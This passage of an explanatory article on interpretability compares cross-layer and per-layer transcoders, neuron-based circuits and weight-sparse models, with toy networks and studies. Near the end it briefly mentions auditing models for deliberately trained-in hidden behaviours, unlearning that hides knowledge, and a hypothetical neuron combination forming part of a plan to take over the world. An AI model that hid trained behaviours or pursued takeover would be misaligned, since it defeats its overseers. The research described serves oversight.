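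The network and the transcoder also respond differently to small changes. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the network's first output falls to 0.9 and the other two stay at 1. In the transcoder, the memorising feature becomes a little less active, so its contribution to all three outputs falls.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah suggests adding a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. Calculating the full table for every input would take a great deal of computation, but comparing the effects of small random changes gives the same result on average. With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared, although the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted.

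A perfect match may not be the right goal for a language model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the Jacobian will contain traces of those things even when they are absent from the text, and a good transcoder should leave those traces out. Olah also warns that a transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian artificially, using features that have large weights but are barely active. The note presents all of this as preliminary.

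Shabalin and Piotrowski have since measured the match in a real model, Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity between the Jacobian of an ordinary per-layer transcoder and that of the MLP was only about 0.3. Almost all of this came from features that closely match single neurons. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05.

These numbers are low, but superposition should keep even a faithful transcoder's score below 1, and no one knows how far below. The measurement covers only very small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the features predict the effects of larger interventions. The measurement does show that a transcoder can reproduce much of an MLP's output without reproducing how the MLP responds to small changes in its input.

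### A network with two known steps

The per-layer transcoder in Olah's example gets the mechanism wrong within one layer. A CLT can also leave out a layer altogether. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show this with a network that they built by hand to compute

(*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*)

Each of the four inputs is either +1 (true) or −1 (false). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the whole expression is true if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*.

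The network has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1)
*f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)
*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1)
*h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

If *a* = 1 and *b* = −1, then *e* = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and *f* = ReLU(−3) = 0. If *a* and *b* are equal, both neurons are 0. So *e* + *f* is 1 when the first pair differs and 0 otherwise, and *g* + *h* does the same for the second pair. The second layer has one neuron, which combines these results:

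*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

There are only 16 possible inputs, and they fall into three cases:

| Case | Number of inputs | *e* + *f* + *g* + *h* | *i* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The network writes each of these nine values in its own direction in the residual stream, so the researchers can follow every step exactly. The inputs determine *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and these four determine *i*.

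Lange and colleagues trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. It learned to reconstruct the outputs of both layers perfectly. But with enough pressure for sparsity, none of its second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features reconstructed both layers' outputs, using their second set of output vectors to write the value of *i* directly.

These eight features act as a lookup table. Four of them each recognise one of the four input combinations that make the expression true and write the correct results for both layers. The other four each detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. The CLT therefore shows the inputs leading to *i* with no step in between.

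An intervention shows the difference. The values *a* = 1, *b* = −1, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1 make *e* and *g* both 1, so *i* = 1. Erasing *e* from the stream before the second layer reads it lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and *i* from 1 to 0. In the CLT's account, *i* doesn't depend on *e*, so it should stay at 1.

Neither of the usual graph scores would reveal the mistake. Because the CLT has no reconstruction error, its graphs would have empty error nodes and a perfect replacement score of 1, even though they would lack half of the circuit.

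A PLT trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly and recovered the real circuit. The PLT's second-layer features read only *e*, *f*, *g* and *h*, and were active only when the expression was true. A PLT can't skip the second layer, because only features that read at that layer can write to its output.

### Why skipping a step is cheap

Lange and colleagues argue that this was not an accident of one training run. A CLT's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction and having few strongly active features, but not keeping the model's intermediate steps. If a shortcut reconstructs the outputs just as well with a lower sparsity penalty, training favours it.

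Extra output vectors add little to the penalty because it depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 4. In general, the total length for writing to *N* layers is about √*N* with one feature and *N* with separate features.

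The tanh function in the penalty used for Claude makes the difference larger for strongly active features. Suppose a feature writes to one layer and the number inside the tanh is 3. Leaving aside the overall coefficient, the penalty is tanh(3), or about 0.995. If the feature writes an equally long vector to a second layer, the number inside the tanh rises to 3 × √2 ≈ 4.24, which adds less than 0.005 to the penalty. A separate feature at the later layer would add another 0.995.

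Some CLTs replace this penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once, which doesn't penalize extra output vectors.

Doing a deep computation in a single step usually takes many more features, and a CLT has a limited number, which restricts how much it can skip the model's own steps. In the XOR network, the CLT had 64 features for 16 possible inputs, so it could easily form a lookup table. Language has far too many possible inputs for a table of whole texts. Lange and colleagues accept that this might force a CLT to keep more of the real steps, but they still expect some of the later layers' work to move into early features, because those features are active anyway and can write to later layers with almost no added penalty.

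### Evidence from language models

If they are right, CLTs for real language models should rely heavily on early features. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the numbers were similar across layers in the PLTs. The researchers trained all the PLTs together with a summed loss, as they did for the CLT, so the difference is unlikely to come from how the loss treats the layers.

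But the pattern may depend on the training method, since the Cross-Layer TopK CLT for Qwen3-8B had more active features in a middle layer than in the average layer.

They also drew attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, including memorised texts, sentences written for the test and random sentences from the internet. In the PLT graphs, all layers contributed about equally to the most likely next token. In the CLT graphs, nearly all the contribution came from the first two layers. This comparison is less well controlled than the one on GPT-2 because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders.

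Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of the same problem in the weights of two public CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They calculated how much of each feature's output goes to later layers. The features that least resembled any neuron at the layer they read from sent the largest share onwards, often over 80%. In late layers, a distinct group of features that matched neurons sent only about half of their output onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are not faithful to the model. But we would also expect this pattern if some features correctly represent work that several layers do together, since no single neuron at one layer would match those features.

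The most detailed example concerns the MIT License, a short legal text that comes with a lot of software. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" with nearly 100% probability. The question is whether the model has only memorised the sentence or also uses its general knowledge of grammar.

The PLT graph suggests that the model predicts "sell" partly through general features and partly through memorisation. One group of features promotes all forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". A second group responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Together, the two groups single out "sell". Some direct connections from words specific to the licence, however, look like memorisation.

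The researchers tested the second group of features on new prompts. The group was active in the expected places in 11 of 20 prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 without. When the researchers reversed the activity of these features at moderate strength, the model continued the licence with "selling" instead of "sell". The same change made forms such as "publishing" more likely in a licence the researchers had invented, which the model can't have memorised.

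They could not find any counterpart to this group in the CLT. The CLT graph connects the features for "sell" mainly to features in the first two layers, which represent individual tokens or are active nearly all the time. Someone reading this graph would conclude that the model simply looks up the memorised sentence.

The two graphs lead to different predictions about how the model would handle an edited licence. If the model partly relies on grammar, it should adapt when someone changes the verbs to another form. If it only looks up the sentence, it might continue with the memorised word anyway.

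This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuit. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a shallow lookup, in which case the CLT would be right and the PLT's extra structure would not exist in the model. The interventions make that less likely, since they show that the grammar features can change the original model's prediction. But they don't show how much the normal prediction depends on those features.

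Goodfire's study of how GPT-2 small completes dates comes closer to a test with a known answer, because earlier work had traced part of the mechanism to neurons. The CLT found useful but narrow features. It also found one that had an effect only when the starting year was 1711, the year in the prompt Goodfire used to choose the features, and another that promoted early years and suppressed later ones, the opposite of what the task requires. Features this narrow look more like entries in a lookup table than the original neurons do. However, Goodfire notes that combining many prompts might have filtered them out, and the 1711 feature is active before numbers in many other kinds of text.

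### Objections to the toy network

When Lange and colleagues shared their results online, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT's output differs from the network's. The reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested trying numbers other than +1 and −1.

One such input shows why this should be easy. If *a* = 3, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 1, then *e* = 3 and the other three first-layer neurons are 0, so *i* = ReLU(3 − 1) = 2. The network gives a positive answer even though the second pair doesn't differ, because one large intermediate value is enough to pass the threshold. There is no reason to expect the same mistake from a lookup table that has only learned the 16 original inputs.

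Lange and colleagues liked the suggestion but did not want to define faithfulness this way. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly and still use different circuits, one for repeated addition and the other for the method taught in schools. The reader replied that such a difference would not matter to them.

The reader's standard seems sufficient for predicting what a model will do on new text, but it is not enough for predicting what happens when someone removes one of the model's internal steps, as in the example with *e*. Removing the repeated additions would break only one of the two multiplying models. Safety researchers who want to remove a dangerous mechanism need to know which steps the model actually uses.

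Another reader argued that a CLT could represent the XOR network faithfully with one layer, since a single layer can compute the whole expression, and that the licence example may just show one feature missing from one CLT. Lange and colleagues answered that the real circuit has two steps, so a one-step account can match its outputs but not its method. They also see the missing feature as a result of the training loss rather than a one-off gap, and said they were working on more examples. So far, the toy network proves that the problem can occur, and the argument about the loss gives a reason to expect it elsewhere, but neither shows how common it is.

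### Fewer errors or more of the real steps

The ability to write across layers is also the main advantage of CLTs. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so information written early makes up a shrinking share of it unless later layers write that information again. A PLT needs a new feature for each repetition. If the dictionary lacks one of these features, the chain breaks and an error node replaces the rest of the path. A CLT can represent the whole chain with one early feature, which is partly why its graphs have shorter paths and higher replacement scores.

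Leaving out later layers simplifies the graph without changing the explanation much if those layers only repeat what an early layer wrote, but it removes a real step if one of them turns the information into something new. Both cases can look the same in a CLT graph, as a direct edge from an early feature to a late one. The Copenhagen and Denmark features that strengthened one another in the PLT graph could be either case, or a mixture.

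So CLTs leave less of the computation in error nodes than PLTs do, but they keep fewer steps and may show a shorter chain than the one the model uses. When the two disagree, the PLT isn't necessarily right. Olah's example shows that a PLT can add a feature for a data point that the model treats like any other.

Lange and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether a later layer repeats information from an earlier one or transforms it. Researchers would stop the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote, while leaving the rest of the residual stream alone. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only repeats the information, but break if that layer transforms it, as happens in the XOR network. The experiment is easy in that network because every value has its own direction. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the right direction to block, and the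 CLT may not have a feature for it.

### Proposed repairs

Lange and colleagues suggest several changes to CLT training, none of which they had tested when they first shared the work. One is to penalise a CLT for having many more active features in some layers than in others, although this could produce spurious features for layers that do very little. Another is to reward features whose activity follows that of real neurons at the same layer. Olah's Jacobian penalty has a similar aim.

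A third option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would rule out the longest shortcuts and make training take much less compute. In a model with 80 layers, a full CLT needs output vectors for 3,240 pairs of layers, while one limited to five layers needs about 400. The limited CLT could still skip steps within those five layers, and would need several features to represent information that the model repeats over a longer stretch.

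Lange and colleagues think the most promising change is a penalty that adds up the lengths of a feature's individual output vectors. The penalty for writing to four layers would then be 4 instead of 2, the same as for four separate features. One reader had already tried this on a small scale with CLTs for Qwen 3 models, and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers. The change also made the tanh penalty harder to tune, because the lengths of the output vectors varied more. The reader suggested adding a separate penalty on those lengths.

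## Circuits built from neurons, sparse weights and other units

Every repair that Lange and colleagues suggest still relies on a transcoder. The alternative is to build circuits from parts the model already has, such as its neurons. A graph that includes every neuron needs no error nodes for the MLP layers, and it can't replace an MLP layer's real steps with a shortcut that transcoder training happened to reward. But a reader would still have to follow a very large number of neurons and know what they mean.

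### Sparse feature circuits

Researchers turned away from neurons as the units of circuits because so many neurons looked unreadable. Before attribution graphs, one of the main alternatives was *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024), which built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and kept whatever the autoencoders missed as error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced the model's performance, so the labelled features alone were not enough for the model to do the tasks.

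Their test of subject-verb agreement became a standard benchmark. The model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In harder sentences, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

### Two changes that made neuron circuits small

Arora and colleagues used this benchmark to ask whether circuits really need learned features. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons. In this model, as in most current ones, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream, *g* and *u*. It passes *g* through a smooth function called SiLU and multiplies the results:

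*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

Since *a* can be negative, a neuron can subtract its fixed vector from the stream as well as add it. Researchers often treat the two signs as separate units, called poles.

Earlier comparisons had treated each number in the MLP's output vector as a neuron. Arora and colleagues first corrected this by using the activations *a*, before the layer combines them. If only one neuron is active, there is one nonzero activation, but the output vector can have 4,096 nonzero entries. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

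The second change was a better estimate of how much each neuron matters. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron in small steps from its value on an altered sentence to its value on the original, and averages the neuron's estimated effect on the output. It took ten backward passes in these experiments and can be noisy in deep models. The replacement, RelP, takes one. It freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, much as an attribution graph does, and also freezes part of each neuron. SiLU(*g*) equals *g* × *σ*(*g*), where *σ* is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. With *σ* held at its recorded value, the neuron becomes a simple product:

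*a* = *σ* × *g* × *u*

Multiplying each input by its gradient would credit all of *a* to *g* and all of *a* again to *u*. RelP therefore halves both credits, so they add up to *a* and the total stays the same from layer to layer.

As Wang and colleagues had done with attention heads, the researchers replaced every neuron outside the circuit with its average activity and compared the logits of the right and wrong verbs. They then replaced the neurons inside the circuit instead. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test and 0 on the second, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with all the candidate neurons replaced. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, making it about as compact as circuits of autoencoder features. The autoencoder circuits could also include error nodes, which cannot be labeled.

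The number 200 makes the circuit sound easier to read than it is. It leaves out the attention heads, which ran normally in these tests and which the model needs to carry information from the subject to the verb. There are also too many connections to read one by one, even though the model is only choosing between two forms of a verb. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference for the correct form.

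### The capital of Texas without a transcoder

The same researchers looked for the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method automatically selected 257 neurons for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these into groups for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", saying a capital and saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same kinds of group in Claude with a transcoder.

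Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

One neuron had a surprisingly large effect on its own. According to its automatically generated description, it responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activity between zero and twice its normal level on 50 questions about state capitals. For most questions, this was enough to change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is better evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour than many transcoder experiments provide, because researchers often have to raise transcoder features to several times their normal activity before the answer changes.

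The circuit is only partly labelled. The 23 neurons are fewer than a tenth of the 257, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. They had also excluded 12 neurons by hand. Some labels in the final diagram fit only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that even a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

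Using neurons removes the error nodes only if the graph keeps every neuron. Cutting the graph to 257 neurons introduces a different kind of error by leaving out the effects of the rest. This error is easier to repair because an omitted neuron, unlike an error node, has inputs of its own, so a researcher who suspects it matters can put it back and trace it.

### How much do transcoders add?

Shabalin and Piotrowski built a small neuron-based replacement for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B. It matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but only with a trained linear map, and nobody has labelled what that map does. Without the map, the fraction of variance left unexplained was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output, and the predictions moved far from the original model's.

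In attribution graphs, neurons had mixed results compared with transcoders. At a practical size of 10 to 100 active units, Google's public Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another common kind of transcoder, which keeps a fixed number of features active, did not.

The two kinds of graph often contain the same units under different names. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both closely match those of a single neuron. They checked 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Neuron features were a minority of each transcoder's features but produced a large share of the feature activity, because they were active more than ten times as often as the others. In late layers of the Gemma 3 family, they accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the 1-billion-parameter model and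 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They were much rarer in early layers.

The researchers also trained transcoders more than once, with different random starting points, and counted how many features had a close match in another run:

| Features in the dictionary | Also found in another run | Of these, matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

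When dictionaries were trained again from a different random starting point, less than a third of the features in the smallest one reappeared, and only about 2% of those in the largest. Two groups that each trained a million features on the same model would therefore produce lists with little overlap. Their features might still describe the same information, divided up differently, and the shared features made up a larger share of the activity than of the list. But it is hard to say what a complete list of features would be if most of its entries depend on the random starting point, whereas the model itself determines the complete list of neurons.

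Some of the remaining transcoder features are useful. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the unit that best detected each phrase and checked whether the phrase appeared where that unit was most active. Transcoder features passed this check for 76% of phrases, while neurons passed for almost none. The transcoder is therefore clearly better for finding out whether a model has a unit for a specific phrase. The gap may be smaller in models with far more neurons, since neurons passed for 20% of phrases in Gemma 4 26B A4B.

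### What one neuron means

A complete list of neurons helps only if people can say what the neurons do. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped write *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly can. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

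On this view, many neurons looked polysemantic because researchers had missed what their inputs share. The best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. In language models, a neuron may start by detecting one pattern and pick up others during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

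This view conflicts with the usual explanation, superposition. The essay reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture of InceptionV1, an image model, made it interpretable. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in an improved version of the same size trained on the same data.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts, and on what counts as one thing. The neuron for Donald Trump, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

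According to the essay, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The earlier study used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. This is a fairer comparison, although the standard for counting a neuron as interpretable has also changed.

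Even by the optimistic figures, 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B are unlabelled. The model has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so this amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

More evidence came in November 2026 from work in an Anthropic research programme. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. These inputs are unrelated in meaning, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Its existing automatic description, based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name.

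In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts together about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved it to most other layers. A neuron's effect is therefore much easier to label than you would expect from the texts that activate it. But explaining why the neuron became active still requires knowing about both the password cracker and the Gospel.

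Facts were more spread out, so Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A researcher can therefore understand much of how a model recalls a fact without finding a single place where it could be removed.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether descriptions of neurons could be used to predict which text activates them. Research agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom contains anything close to the neuron's subject.

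A harder test was to switch a neuron off and substitute values that a model had predicted for each token from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. The result applies only when the neuron is strongly active, which is also when it affects the model most. Tigges and colleagues report that most of a neuron's influence comes from its top 3% of positive values and its bottom 3% of negative ones.

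Labels for single neurons, like labels for features, don't describe the circuits. The Hindustan Times article reports Nanda's worry that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture by looking at what individual neurons do. In the article's example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks.

In passages of the essay that thezvi quotes, Cammarata replies to this by comparing interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece limits what the pieces around it can be. Understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most for safety. If so, complete circuits would become easier to find as more of the network is understood. Nobody has understood enough of a large language model to test this.

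Neurons already have practical advantages for safety work. Developers often train a finished model further. Researchers can then compare its neurons one by one with those of the earlier version, whereas a transcoder trained on the earlier version may no longer fit. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used this kind of comparison to help an auditor find behaviours deliberately trained into a model. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, most of which seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but those classifiers can find only what their trainers thought to label.

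### How many neurons does one token need?

Goodfire also measured how many neurons a model can do without. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the model's performance depends on a small share of these activations.

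A small share of a large model can still be a large number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took the same 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all of their neurons. These came from four families:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
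|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons that a model needs falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the model grows, but the total number of neurons increases 36-fold. The largest model therefore needs 286,000 neurons for a single token. Inspecting each one for a second would take more than three days, not counting the connections between them.

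Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts that the router chooses. Goodfire left this shared expert untouched. With it included, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, still above the original 7.8%.

These counts are hundreds of times larger than the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, mainly because the two tests measure different things. The agreement test compares the logits of two forms of one verb, so a circuit could pass it without containing any neurons that make a verb more likely to come next. Prediction loss depends on the probability of the correct next word, across all kinds of text, so the remaining neurons have to support everything the model is doing at that point. A small circuit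 can therefore explain a narrow behavior well even when no small circuit explains the model's full prediction.

Keeping the most active neurons is also a crude selection method, because a neuron can be strongly active and have little effect on the output. A better method might stay within the limit with fewer neurons. Many neurons might also belong to groups that a person could describe in one phrase, as in the Dallas circuit. So although the counts show that a list of individual neurons is very long, a shorter description might still be accurate.

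Error nodes help explain why transcoder graphs are so much shorter. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had only about 235 active features per token, but its error nodes accounted for more than a fifth of the variance in the MLP outputs. So far, researchers have had to choose between a short description with substantial error and a nearly exact one that is too long to read.

### Training a model to have fewer connections

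Both options take the model as it is, whereas OpenAI's interpretability team has tried to train models whose circuits are small from the start. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero throughout training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few incoming and outgoing connections. This goes further than the sparse attention of Draye and colleagues, which removed links between token positions in already trained models.

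To find circuits, the team wrote simple tasks about Python code and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do each one. They gave every part a switch, replaced switched-off parts with their average activity, and adjusted the switches to keep as few parts on as possible while holding the task's loss below a target. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

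In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and a second distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the text. A person can check each step against the weights, including why the head attends where it does. Standard attribution graphs leave out that explanation.

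Another circuit works out how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that extra text would dilute this average and could make the model miscount, and it did. This strongly supports their explanation, because they hadn't used those mistakes to find the circuit.

The drawback is that sparser models predict text less well than denser models of the same size. Larger models gave a better combination of capability and small circuits, but the team could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. It also estimated that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way.

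The small circuits are also limited to single tasks, so they don't give a complete account of even these small models. To explain existing models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate between the activity of the two. The first results were promising, but the maps are approximate, so a sparse model connected in this way can fail to match the ordinary model's steps, just as a transcoder can.
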